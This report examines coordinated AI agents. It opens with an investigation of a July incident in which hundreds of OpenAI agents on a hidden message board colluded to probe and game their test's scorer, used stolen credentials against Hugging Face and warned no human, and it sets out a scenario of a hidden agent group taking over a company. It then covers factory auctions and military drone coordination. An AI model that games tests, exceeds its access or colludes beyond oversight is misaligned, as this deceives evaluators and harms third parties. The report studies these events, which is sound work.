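The claim that the agent had nothing to lose came from the agents' mistaken belief about scoring. Many had already seen the answer to their task by an unintended route and thought this disqualified them. They called such agents "poisoned". One poisoned agent with a very large budget left concluded "Sacrifice rational" because it reasoned that its prospects were probably close to zero anyway.

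Agents that still expected to score were sometimes more cautious. The one that first proposed using submissions to study the scorer prepared its own experiment, then cancelled it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too great. Some of the sacrifices were therefore smaller than they look. Even so, a purely selfish agent with nothing to gain would have had no reason to help the others.

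The group reached some milestones that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. They accept that this is hard to establish without more experiments. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during these days, and some of their coordination may have distracted them from their goal. OpenAI ran no comparison with agents that could not communicate, so the incident is weaker evidence of a team's advantage than Park and colleagues' controlled trials.

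### Why nearly all of them joined the attack

Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in the attack, though some may have done so only briefly. This figure cannot be applied to OpenAI's agents in general, because most of the tens of thousands in the test never used the board, and the 533 were already communicating without authorisation, usually because they had been given an impossible task.

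Wijk and colleagues had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever might be useful | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
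| Reset the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents or strengthen the group | 21 |

For about 60 of them, the main reason seemed to be understanding or reaching the scorer, and for about 30 it seemed to be finding solutions or other agents' records. Many already had an answer and were trying to find out how to get it accepted, whereas Fortune (2026) had described the agents in July as looking for answers that would let them pass the test. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two main reasons were often hard to separate.

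The agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this in its reasoning but then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others rejected some actions but carried on with others. An agent with a key that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines decided not to do either, but kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the board for permission to email a researcher and request access to a private dataset. Another agent, which had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system.

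Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take any part because it recognised the activity as malicious. None of the agents in the roughly 1,300 transcripts warned a person. Only three to six considered it, and they dropped the idea because they thought it was not their job or saw no easy way to do it. A few turned to the message board instead, treating it as the proper authority.

### What made it possible

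Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, which the test's developers had not intended. Agents with such tasks had no legitimate way to succeed, so they searched widely for something else to try, which led them to each other. An agent that gave up easily would probably have stopped before it found the board. OpenAI says persistence is valuable in a model but can amplify misalignment.

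The false belief about scoring then gave the agents a reason to keep working together. Without it, many would probably have submitted the answers they had worked out on the first evening. That would still have been cheating, but they would have had little reason to study the scorer for days or attack another company for clues. Because of the belief, poisoned agents also thought they had little to lose by risking their tasks.

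Neither condition explains why agents shared their discoveries so freely. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may be part of the reason. The agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. OpenAI also reports that it trained the research model while agents were using the earlier, unauthorised board, so the model may have learned to look for such channels, although neither report establishes that it did.

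### A collective, a tribe or many copies

The agents' language suggests a common purpose. They wrote of "peers" and "the collective", and many posted discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues looked for agents that took advantage of others' work while contributing little, and noticed none. On 13 July, an agent found that a stolen credential had stopped working and decided it should still tell the others. Levesque and colleagues expected this kind of warning from a real team.

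But only 21 of the 100 agents in the table gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack, while 97 wanted something from the scorer. The common purpose seems to have been more evident in how the agents treated each other than in why they attacked Hugging Face.

Morris, who calls the agents a tribe, believes that norms, sacrifices for the group and institutions emerged among them in the same order as in human prehistory. He attributes such sacrifices in humans to people emulating prestigious members of their group. The dates loosely fit this order, with conventions for addressing messages appearing on the first evening, risky experiments on 9 July and signatures on 13 July. The signatures outlasted the agents that introduced them because later agents rediscovered the board and began using them too.

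The comparison is weaker on how these practices arose. Recruits responded to assignments, pressure and estimates of their own chances, with little sign that they were emulating admired peers. Morris attributes the identity badges to impostors, but the first incident that Wijk and colleagues describe was an accident. One agent did worry about deliberate deception, however. Mailboxes and digital signatures are also standard tools that a model can learn about from its training text. The agents were mostly applying existing ideas to a new situation, so they could adopt in days what took people much longer.

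Much of the behaviour is also consistent with many copies of one model each pursuing the same kind of score. Nearly all the agents ran the same model and had similar instructions, so they often met the same obstacle and thought of the same solution, as with the two mailboxes. They also understood messages that seemed too cryptic to make sense on their own, perhaps because the sender and the reader were so alike. On this reading, hundreds of agents joined the attack because each had the same reason to join.

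But each agent had a separate score, so this explanation does not account for agents giving help that gained them nothing. The best explanation on present evidence is that the agents shared a problem and also tended to help other agents, a tendency that may come at least partly from training. An experiment could test this by giving agents solvable tasks and a good chance of success, then asking them to risk that chance to help others. Wijk and colleagues could not run such tests on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

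### Cotra's assessment

In a personal assessment after the investigation, Cotra wrote that she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and were looking for answers. She was surprised by the scale of the organisation, its aims and the agents' willingness to take risks for each other. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, she wrote, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

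She later explained that she did not expect a takeover within six months, but she thinks agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company by then. Such a group could interfere with the systems meant to detect it and recruit more capable models as the company developed them. It might eventually control the company's work, at a time when governments and armed forces had come to depend on the company's AI.

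The July agents made little effort to hide from people, and Cotra thinks they could easily have tried harder if they had been worried about human investigators. That is a reason to take the incident seriously, but it also shows how far the incident was from what she fears. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no evidence that they wanted lasting control of OpenAI. Her phrase "more than halfway" expresses how alarmed she was, since nobody can measure the distance to a takeover.

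### How far the investigation can be trusted

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, starting with about 80 transcripts and ending with about 1,300. After the second visit, OpenAI estimated that they had seen only about 30% of the relevant activity. They estimate that their final collection contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and they could identify the likely author of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages. The figures for the number of agents and messages are therefore much more reliable than the explanations of motives.

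Those explanations depend heavily on AI. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. They overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the analysing agents had lied. Even if they had read the transcripts correctly, Newport's doubts about written reasoning would still apply.

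OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about the events of 7 to 13 July. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. It allowed the investigators to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase others. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it.

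Some readers objected that an investigation on these terms could not be independent. OpenAI controlled what the investigators saw and could publish, and could refuse to invite them back after a future incident. Others thought the team too small and its questions too narrow, and criticised the use of a model that had taken part in the attack. In OpenAI's defence, one reader pointed out that it had twice invited the investigators to return and examine more data.

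Wijk and colleagues had addressed their independence in the report itself. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. Their candour makes the report easier to judge, but it cannot replace an investigation that does not need the company's consent for access or publication.

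## Coordinated agents in manufacturing

Agents in factories usually follow rules that engineers set in advance, unlike the OpenAI agents in the July incident, which made up their rules as they went along. Factory agents were working this way long before language models existed. They also have less room for mistakes, because a bad decision can jam a production line or injure somebody.

The term "factory agents" can mean three different things, and success with one is poor evidence that the others will work. Scheduling agents are programs that represent machines, orders or workpieces and exchange short messages in a fixed format to decide which machine does which job. Fleets of robots carry goods or work on parts in a shared space, where the main difficulty is staying out of each other's way. Language-model agents read fault reports, manuals and requests in ordinary language, and suggest a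 diagnosis or a plan.

### How machines bid for work

Scheduling agents often allocate work by auction. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) sets out the classic method. An agent with a job to assign, called the manager, announces it to the others. The announcement contains a short description of the job, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should include and a deadline for bids. Agents that meet the conditions decide whether to bid. The manager awards the job to the best bidder, which becomes the contractor. A contractor can split its job and announce the parts, which makes it a manager too.

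Both sides can choose whom to work with. Smith's example was a network that tracked vehicles over a large area. Each sensor looked for the nearest manager, to avoid communication problems, while each manager looked for a group of sensors that covered its whole area. They could agree without any agent having information about the state of the entire network.

However, a series of awards that are each sensible can produce a poor plan. Suppose a factory has two machines and two jobs, which take the following times in minutes.

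| | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 30 | 90 |
| Machine B | 20 | 25 |

The factory announces job 1 first and awards each job to the machine that would finish it soonest. B wins job 1 because it can finish in 20 minutes and A needs 30. For job 2, A offers to finish in 90 minutes. B has to complete job 1 first, so it offers 20 + 25 = 45 minutes and wins again. B therefore does both jobs in 45 minutes while A stands idle. If A had taken job 1, B could have started job 2 immediately, and both jobs would have been finished in 30 minutes.

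Both machines gave accurate bids, but the first auction did not account for how much more job 2 would need machine B. If the factory had announced job 2 first, B would have won it with 25 minutes and A would have won job 1 with 30 minutes against B's 45, which is the best plan. Machines could also bid on both jobs together, so that the factory could compare complete plans. This is easy with two jobs, because two machines can divide them in only four ways, but they can divide 20 jobs in more than a million ways.

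Auctions become more useful when something goes wrong. Suppose B breaks down 5 minutes into the 30-minute plan, and the repair will take two hours. If job 2 waits for B and then restarts from the beginning, it ends after 5 + 120 + 25 = 150 minutes. If the factory announces job 2 again instead, A can offer to start it after job 1 and finish at 30 + 90 = 120 minutes. A wins the job, which saves the factory 30 minutes. If the repair took only 30 minutes, B could offer to finish after 60 minutes and would keep the job.

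A central planner that recalculated immediately would make the same choices. But in a large factory it would need current information on every machine and order, whereas an auction involves only the interrupted job and the machines that could take it. The auction's result depends on how accurate the bids are, so in this example B needs a realistic estimate of its repair time.

### Orders, machines and recipes in PROSA

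*Reference architecture for holonic manufacturing systems* (1998), a paper from KU Leuven in Belgium, proposed which types of agents a factory should have, which the contract net does not specify. The paper introduced the PROSA architecture, named for product, resource, order and staff. Each is a type of "holon", a word the writer Arthur Koestler coined for something that is complete in itself and also part of something larger.

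*Design of Holonic Manufacturing Systems* (Van Brussel and Valckenaers, 2017) explains how the types of holon divide the work. A product holon holds the operations that a type of product needs and the quality it has to reach. A resource holon represents a machine, vehicle or other scarce resource and keeps its timetable. An order holon is responsible for getting one order made. It asks the product holon which operations could come next, and asks the resource holons when they could carry them out and with what result. It then chooses the most attractive route and reserves time on the machines. Reservations lapse unless the order holon keeps confirming them, so a cancelled order does not block a machine for long.

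Each order holon tries to get the best result for its own order, which can lead to the same waste as in the two-machine example. Staff holons are meant to reduce this waste. A staff holon might run a central scheduling program and advise job 1 to use machine A, but an order holon may ignore the advice if it finds a significantly better solution. Job 1 would finish 10 minutes earlier on B, so an order holon that considers only its own order might reject the plan that is best for the factory. Van Brussel and Valckenaers accept this risk because a schedule that order holons can't depart from becomes useless as soon as a machine fails. A developer who adopts their design still has to decide how large an advantage justifies ignoring the advice.

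### DaimlerChrysler's cylinder heads

The car maker DaimlerChrysler tried auctions in a working factory. *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control* (Bussmann and Schild, 2000) describes the line, which made cylinder heads for engines in Stuttgart. Every workpiece, machine and conveyor switch had its own agent. When a workpiece left a machine, the workpiece's agent announced the operations it still needed. The agents of machines that could do the next operation replied with the length of the machine's queue and the number of operations it could do in a row. The workpiece's agent chose the machine with the shortest queue and used the number of operations to break ties.

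A machine's queue count included pieces it had finished that did not yet have a next machine. Once the count reached a limit, the machine stopped accepting work. If a machine near the end of the line failed, finished pieces would build up at the machines before it, which would then stop accepting work too. This would continue back to the start of the line, where the loader would feed in fewer pieces. This kept the conveyors from filling up and jamming. A jam can reduce output long after workers have repaired the machine that caused it.

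Limits on queues can also cause deadlock. For example, two full machines may each hold a piece that only the other can process, so neither can make room. Bussmann and Schild therefore let full machines bid with a warning attached. A workpiece with no better option could then join the queue of a full machine further back. After this change, only a machine further forward in the line could hold up another. The line can never get stuck in this way, because a circle of blocked machines would need each one to be held up by a machine further forward, which is impossible.

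In a simulation of 63 hours with 36 machines, the system produced 70.54 workpieces an hour, or 99.7% of the theoretical maximum of 70.73. Existing lines at the time reached 75% at most. The auctions do not account for all of the difference, because the new line also had at least two machines for every operation and three parallel conveyors that let pieces travel around a broken machine. A fairer test would have compared the auctions with an ordinary scheduling program on the same equipment.

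DaimlerChrysler installed a prototype in 1999 alongside an existing line, and in tests the prototype's output was close to what the simulation had predicted. The company later moved the prototype, added two machines, and used it for five years until it stopped making that type of cylinder head. This was routine production, but the company never built a second installation.

### Why few factories followed

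DaimlerChrysler's reasons were economic. The new line could make almost any mixture of products, but in practice a line rarely handles more than two or three main variants at once. Simpler equipment, which moved pieces between machines from an overhead frame, raised output by a similar amount and cost less. The company would have had to pay immediately for flexibility that it might need later or not at all.

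Karnouskos and Leitão (2017), in *Key Contributing Factors to the Acceptance of Agents in Industrial Environments*, call progress since that first installation "at best incremental". Agents can redirect work only if the factory has spare or flexible machines, which increases the initial investment. Engineers often have to connect each device separately, and existing standards for communication between agents did not cover many of factories' needs. Managers also dislike systems whose overall behaviour is hard to predict, and they cannot easily estimate the financial benefit in advance.

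Karnouskos and Leitão asked 118 people about eight groups of such factors. The answers supported all eight, so they are little help in deciding which obstacle to remove first. Half of the respondents worked at universities, so the survey may not reflect how factory managers decide.

Agents are also unsuitable for some of the work. Karnouskos and Leitão cite an estimate that agents would benefit about 30% of the world's control tasks and 60% of its diagnostic tasks. Agents are better suited to tasks where a plan can wait a few seconds than to those where a late answer counts as a failure, such as controlling a moving arm.

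### Robots that share a floor

Warehouses already routinely use large fleets of robots. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot and that a new AI model for directing the fleet would cut the robots' travel time by 10%. That figure is Amazon's own, and it measures travel time rather than output. If travel takes up a third of the time needed for an order, for example, a 10% cut in travel time saves only about 3% of the total.

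Traffic software can assign jobs and routes to all the robots in a fleet, so the robots do not have to negotiate with each other or understand what the others are doing. This works well in a warehouse where one company owns every robot, controls the floor and keeps people out of the robots' area.

Robot arms are harder to coordinate when they work close together, because each arm's movements limit where the others can go. Engineers often plan these movements by hand. In a 2025 *Science Robotics* paper, researchers from University College London, Google DeepMind and the robotics company Intrinsic presented RoboBallet, a system that learned to plan such movements through trial and error in simulation. It could direct eight arms through 40 tasks in a shared space and handle layouts that were not in its training. The tasks consisted of reaching given points without a collision, whereas welding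 or assembly also requires the right force, timing and order of steps. Because RoboBallet uses one model to direct all the arms, it is evidence for better central planning and has little bearing on whether separate agents cooperate well.

Teams of humanoid robots have appeared mainly in demonstrations by their makers. The Chinese company UBTech, for instance, showed several of its humanoids working together in a car factory in 2025. Factory managers cannot tell from a video of robots sharing a load how many parts the robots move in an hour, how often a person has to step in, or whether a conveyor would do the same work more cheaply.

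### From bidding to conversation

Language models have changed what researchers want factory agents to do. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 publications about industrial agents built on large general-purpose models, mostly language models, and compares these publications with an earlier review that mainly covered older kinds of agent.

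| | Older systems | Systems built on large models |
|---|---|---|
| Assisting users, as a share of all purposes | 0% | 30.9% |
| Planning, as a share of all purposes | 35.6% | 6.5% |
| Scheduling, as a share of all purposes | 15.3% | 4.8% |
| Systems that interact with people | 29% | 66% |
| Systems that negotiate | 42% | 3% |

Only 3 of the 88 newer systems showed any negotiation between agents. Most of the newer agents therefore do different work from the older ones and do not replace them. They explain, monitor and advise, while ordinary algorithms remain better at well-defined calculations such as scheduling. The comparison is rough because the two reviews selected publications differently and fewer than a quarter of the newer systems concerned production. The rest were for areas such as power grids, computer networks and engineering design.

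Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, expects language-model agents to move into the older agents' territory and beyond it. He uses the term "Agent Manufacturing" for a factory whose main means of coordination is reasoning by agents built on large models. To qualify, a system has to meet six conditions:

- it accepts goals in ordinary language;
- it makes long plans, with many steps;
- it uses machines and software, including tools for which nobody specifically trained it;
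- its agents negotiate with each other;
- it remembers and learns from earlier work;
- people can override and audit it.

Zhang says the older agents have "thin autonomy". They can choose whether to bid, but the designer has fixed the messages, the rules of the auction and the goal. An agent with "thick autonomy" can change the arrangement. In his example, a customer orders a plastic housing for a medical device. One agent proposes a design and warns that a change in wall thickness may leave a dent. Another plans the production, and a third finds that the best press is busy, so the agents split a job between two machines. When a dimension later begins to drift, a quality agent flags recent work on the cooling system as a possible cause, because it may have upset the mould's temperature, and asks a maintenance agent to check. People approve the design and any risky action.

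No factory works like this yet, as Zhang acknowledges. The agents on the DaimlerChrysler line did negotiate, but they could not accept a goal in ordinary language or change the rules. Today's assistants tend to have the opposite strengths. Smart Industry's *Inside the rise of manufacturing ‘co-intelligence’ in real factory operations* (2025) describes a trial by the sensor maker SICK of an agent from the German company Bosch. A technician asked the agent about a real production problem and rejected its answer. An hour later he came back and said it had been right, because it had used data from another plant to find a deeper fault. The agent could handle an open question and draw on past experience, but it was advising one person, not negotiating with other agents.

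If negotiation requires agents to bargain, at most three of Henkel and colleagues' 88 systems could qualify. If direct coordination is enough, as Zhang's more detailed wording suggests, more might meet the negotiation condition, since 60 of the systems showed some form of coordination. They would still have to meet the other five conditions, and coordination by such agents would have to be the main way the factory runs.

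### Claims without a comparison

The Smart Industry article also reports savings of around $1.18 million per plant each year. Its author, who is responsible for selling these products at Bosch, does not say how many plants this figure covers or how the savings were calculated, and he does not compare them with plants that did not use the agents. The story about the technician also leaves out information a factory needs. It shows that the agent can be right when an expert disagrees, but not how often the agent is wrong or how much time its wrong answers waste.

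Zhang also repeats figures from a supplier, Siemens, which says that throughput rose by 20% and capital spending fell by 10% to 15% in its work with PepsiCo. The agents helped to redesign facilities and test the changes in simulation, so even if the figures are accurate, they do not show that a team of agents can run a factory.

A more convincing trial would switch the agents on and off in alternate weeks on the same line, and record output, downtime, faulty parts and how often workers corrected the agents. Trials like this are hard to find in the published research. Henkel and colleagues point out that companies may keep their most advanced systems confidential, so agents may be in wider use than the literature suggests. But other factories can't use confidential results as evidence.

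### What can go wrong on a production line

Language-model agents can take seconds to answer, and the delay is hard to predict. During a two-second delay, a robot arm moving at one metre per second travels two metres. An agent can therefore decide which job comes next, but a fast controller with fixed rules has to handle movement and braking. Henkel and colleagues counted 27 systems as capable of working in real time, but they accepted this description even from publications that gave no response time.

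Wrong information leads to bad decisions even when the agents reason well. If a faulty counter on DaimlerChrysler's line had shown an empty queue, workpieces would have kept going to a machine that was already full. In Zhang's example, the dimension that appears to drift might be correct and the gauge faulty. Asking a second agent does not help if it relies on the same gauge, so the factory needs an independent measurement. Language models also make errors of their own. Publications in Henkel and colleagues' review often mention invented facts, numerical mistakes, and different answers to the same question.

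Robots that use large models to see and move are also still imprecise. Zhang cites a 2025 test in which one such model, after extra training for industrial work, succeeded in about 60% of simple grasping tasks. When it had to place objects precisely, it missed by up to 2.2 centimetres. The moulded parts in his example must be accurate to thousandths of a millimetre.

Agents with different goals can undo each other's work. For example, one agent might turn off a furnace to save energy just as another brings forward an order that needs it. A shared score for the whole factory would reduce such conflicts, but someone would have to decide how much a late delivery matters compared with a higher energy bill.

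Faults can also travel along the line. DaimlerChrysler's limits on queues contain a stoppage, but they don't help when a machine keeps running and drills every hole slightly off centre. Later machines will keep working on parts that end up as scrap. Inspection between steps limits the loss if the inspecting agent is allowed to hold parts back.

Authority to stop work needs more than one level. An agent can usually refuse a new job without much harm, but shutting down the whole line is expensive, and an agent that did so at every doubtful reading would soon lose the workers' trust. When somebody is in danger, negotiation between agents would take too long, so a separate safety system has to be able to stop the machines without any agent's approval. The agents should not be able to overrule it.

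### What the safety rules require

Safety rules already deal with groups of machines, whether or not AI coordinates them. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, has one part on the robot itself and another on the complete installation, including the tools, other machines and people nearby. The company that assembles the installation has to assess its risks as a whole, because two robots that are safe separately can still trap a worker between them. If agents are free to reassign work, the assessment has to cover every combination of machines and tasks they might choose, so it is simpler to restrict them to combinations that somebody has already checked.

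The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires that where manufacturers design machines to work together, an emergency stop on one also stops connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. Releasing the stop must not restart anything. If a machine has some autonomy and its behaviour changes through learning, its control system must keep it within a defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. An outside body must assess systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function. An agent that only decides the order of jobs would normally not need that assessment if separate equipment keeps people safe whatever the agent decides.

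The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI systems that serve as safety components. Zhang expected these requirements to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The technical difficulty will remain after those dates. Because their agents followed a few fixed rules, Bussmann and Schild could prove that their line would never get stuck. Nobody can do the same analysis for everything a language model might propose, and Zhang points out that the usual standards for safety controls assume that engineers can examine the logic completely. One solution is to let language-model agents make proposals and have a simpler program, whose behaviour engineers can check, accept or reject them. Researchers have begun to combine language models with holonic systems such as PROSA in this way, but these combinations still lack the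 safety analysis needed for certification.

### What is routine, on trial and proposed

Warehouse fleets under central direction are in routine use. Auctions between machines have also proved themselves in daily production, but in few places.

Most industrial agents built on large models are still being tested. Henkel and colleagues rated the 88 systems in their review on a nine-level scale of technological maturity. Three quarters were at levels 4 to 6, which run from laboratory tests to demonstrations. Only eight systems, or 9.1%, were at levels 7 to 9, which run from a prototype in realistic conditions to normal operation. Their search for publications ended in September 2025, so it missed newer systems. Assistants that help technicians find faults are probably the closest to wide use, because technicians can check the advice before acting on it.

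Factories in which language-model agents negotiate and run production together are so far only a proposal, but governments have started to plan for wider use of industrial agents. According to Zhang, China aims to have 1,000 industrial agents at work by 2027, though that target would include agents that work separately as well as those that work in teams.

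## Coordinated agents in military operations

Armed forces want teams of agents for two jobs. In a headquarters, agents built on language models can gather information, draft plans and run simulations for the officers who make the decisions. In the field, groups of drones and other uncrewed vehicles can divide a task among themselves. Both jobs are harder than running a production line because an opponent is trying to jam the agents' radios and feed them false information.

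### Agents on a planning staff

In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which connects the Pentagon with technology companies, chose Scale AI to lead the Thunderforge project. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) describes it as a prototype to speed up large-scale military planning. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that it combines Scale's agents with language models from Microsoft and with Lattice, a system from the arms company Anduril. The US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to receive it first. MeriTalk reports that, according to the contract announcement, the agents would simulate wargames and use them to refine proposed courses of action. Defense One (2025) lists the intended uses as developing campaigns, allocating resources across a region and assessing strategy. These accounts all date from the start of the contract, so they describe plans for Thunderforge and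 report no results.

Research on military training gives more detail about how such a team works. Ustun (2025), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, describes a system that his laboratory at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies built with experts from the Army University. The system writes operations orders for training exercises. These orders tell each unit where to go, when and with what support. An orchestrator gives each part of the order to a different helper. One helper analyses the terrain and marks possible routes with waypoints. Another uses those waypoints to predict where each unit will be at a given time, and others choose the forces or invent the political background.

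Ustun's laboratory varies the degree of human control by task. For some tasks, the agents offer several options and a person chooses. For others, they write a complete draft that a person must approve. Routine summaries are largely automatic, although people can still review them. The agents still make mistakes with coordinates and sometimes confuse directions on a map. These errors are serious in a document about movement, and readers may miss them because the surrounding text is fluent. Ustun also warns that when many agents contribute to a plan, it becomes hard to see how a particular decision was made.

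Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer for AI, argues for agent teams in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He thinks people are bad at judging their own plans and that agents could point out errors that officers overlook. He prefers separate agents to one model that writes every side of a discussion, because each agent has to react to what another has written, as actors do in improvised theatre. He expects officers to resist, because they can unplug a computer that criticises them. Copies of one model would also tend to overlook the same weakness in a plan, so the agent criticising it would need a different model or information that the planners did not have.

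*Designing better human-machine teams*, from the research institute SRI, describes a program that instead uses AI to design the team itself. The program divides a mission into tasks and assigns them to people and machines, then uses simulations to compare many possible teams. SRI's researchers found that language models on their own tended to produce teams whose members could not easily observe or direct each other. They therefore added a doctrine, a set of rules known to every person and agent on the team. The doctrine also makes members' behaviour easier to predict when they lose contact.

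None of this research gives figures for how much better or faster the plans were. Ustun reports that several agents clearly outperformed one at designing physics puzzles, a simpler task on which his laboratory first tried the method, but he does not say by how much. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, officers took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while software produced ten in about eight seconds. A general involved in the work said that not all of the software's plans were viable. If an officer needed two minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the officers took to produce three. The experiment compared software with people, so it doesn't show whether a team of agents plans better than a single one.

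Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents did best when the agents could search different sources at once, and worst when each step depended on the one before. This suggests that a team might help a staff gather information, which resembles the first kind of task. Writing the plan is closer to the second, because changing one unit's route affects its supplies, its timing and the units next to it.

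### Sharing out tasks when the radio fails

In a factory auction, one agent announces a job and receives all the bids. A group of drones cannot rely on a single auctioneer, because that drone may be out of range or destroyed. In 2009, Han-Lim Choi, Luc Brunet and Jonathan How at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which works without an auctioneer.

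Each drone keeps a list showing the best bid it knows of for each task and which drone made it. The drones then repeat two steps. First, each drone adds tasks to its own plan, called a bundle, wherever it can beat the listed bid. Then it exchanges lists with the drones it can reach. If it learns of a better bid for one of its tasks, it gives up that task and every task it added later, because it had calculated those later bids for a route it will no longer fly.

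Suppose three drones have to photograph a bridge, a mill and a school along a flooded road. Each drone can take up to two sites. For each site, the drones bid the number of minutes they need to get there, and the lowest bid wins. Drone B can communicate with A and C, but A and C are too far apart to communicate with each other. The drones would need the following times to fly straight to each site.

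| | Bridge | Mill | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 8 | 16 | 9 |
| Drone B | 5 | 3 | 22 |
| Drone C | 9 | 1 | 26 |

At first, each drone plans as if it were alone. A plans to reach the bridge after 8 minutes and then the school after 25. B plans to reach the mill after 3 minutes and then the bridge after 11. C plans to reach the mill after 1 minute and then the bridge after 9.

When the drones exchange lists, B learns that C can reach the mill sooner and A can reach the bridge sooner, so it gives up both. But without the detour to the mill, B can reach the bridge in 5 minutes, which beats A's 8, and then the school by minute 22, which beats A's 25. After the next exchange, A gives up both of its sites and recalculates. It can fly straight to the school in 9 minutes, so it wins the school back. C learns about the bridge from B and keeps only the mill. The drones will photograph all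 three sites within 9 minutes, although A and C never exchanged a message.

Choi and colleagues proved that the drones will agree on a plan if messages keep getting through, and that the plan's total value will be at least half the best possible. The proof assumes that taking on one task never makes another more valuable for the same drone.

If the link between A and B fails before they exchange anything, both will visit the bridge and the school, which wastes time but misses no site. Losing a drone is worse, because if C crashes after winning the mill, the others will still treat the mill as assigned to C. The group therefore needs a rule for lost contact, such as offering a drone's tasks to the others after several minutes without a message. This rule will sometimes send a second drone to a site when the first was only out of range. As in a factory auction, the bids also have to be accurate.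 A drone with a faulty position sensor could win a site by bidding one minute for a trip that would take more than twenty.

### From DARPA's trials to language models

The military research agency DARPA tested this kind of cooperation long before anyone connected drones to language models. Its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme dealt with lost communications. In tests in Arizona that DARPA reported in 2019, up to six real aircraft flew alongside up to 24 simulated ones, supervised at first by a commander. When communications became poor or failed, the aircraft kept pursuing the commander's aims, shared what they found and adjusted their tasks.

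Another DARPA programme, OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), aimed to operate groups of up to 250 small air and ground robots in towns. In its last field experiment, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell in 2021, operators assigned prepared tactics to groups of robots instead of steering each one. Both programmes held their trials on military ranges, so they are good evidence that such cooperation is technically possible, but weaker evidence of how well it would work against an enemy who had studied it.

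In early 2026, the US start-up Scout AI demonstrated a system that uses large models for the same purpose. According to Jacobs in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, an operator entered a command into the company's program, Fury Orchestrator. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) planned the mission and passed instructions to models with around 10 billion parameters on an off-road vehicle and several drones. The vehicle drove to its destination and released the drones, which found an empty truck. One drone then flew into the truck and detonated an explosive charge without real-time human intervention.

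In its own account of what appears to be the same test, the company says that Fury submits its plan to the commander for approval before starting and that a person supervises the mission (Scout AI, 2026). The two accounts are compatible, since a person can approve a plan and watch the mission without directing the final attack.

When one drone identified the target, Fury, the orchestrator, redirected the others and decided what should happen next. It also worked out how to command each vehicle by reading the vehicle's documentation, so engineers did not have to rewrite the control software. The machines coordinated through Fury, so they would have to manage without it if an enemy cut the connection. Scout AI says its system can work with poor communications but gives no results from a test with jamming.

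A single successful demonstration is also weak evidence of reliability. A system that works one time in twenty would still have a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, and Scout has not said how many attempts it made. It estimated that the system needed at least another year of development before it was ready for deployment. OODAloop reports that Scout intends its model to help with logistics first and to control autonomous weapons soon afterwards. The US Army's 1st Cavalry Division has used technology from Scout and 19 other companies in training, and expects to take the products that work well on its next deployment in 2027.

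Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, told reporters that the United States has to try such uses of AI to stay competitive. But he cautioned that it is hard to verify that these models are reliable and secure. Jacobs points out that similar civilian models sometimes fail at much simpler tasks, such as online shopping.

### How much the drones over Ukraine coordinate

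Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) argues that drones come close to being a swarm only if they exchange information and change their behaviour as a group, for instance by redistributing tasks after losses. Reports on the war in Ukraine often call any large drone attack a swarm, but *Drone Swarms* argues that most are not. A hundred drones that take off together and follow fixed routes are a salvo. Drones can also follow synchronised plans without communicating, which may look like a swarm from the ground, but people have done all the coordinating in advance.

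By that standard, Russia's largest attacks are salvos. Russia sends hundreds of Shahed-type attack drones at a time, mixed with decoys, to overload Ukrainian air defences. Militarnyi finds no public evidence that these drones divide targets among themselves in flight. The same is true of Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine used 117 small drones to strike air bases deep inside Russia on 1 June 2025. Its success came from 18 months of human planning. Both sides have therefore achieved a great deal in combat with drones that hardly cooperate.

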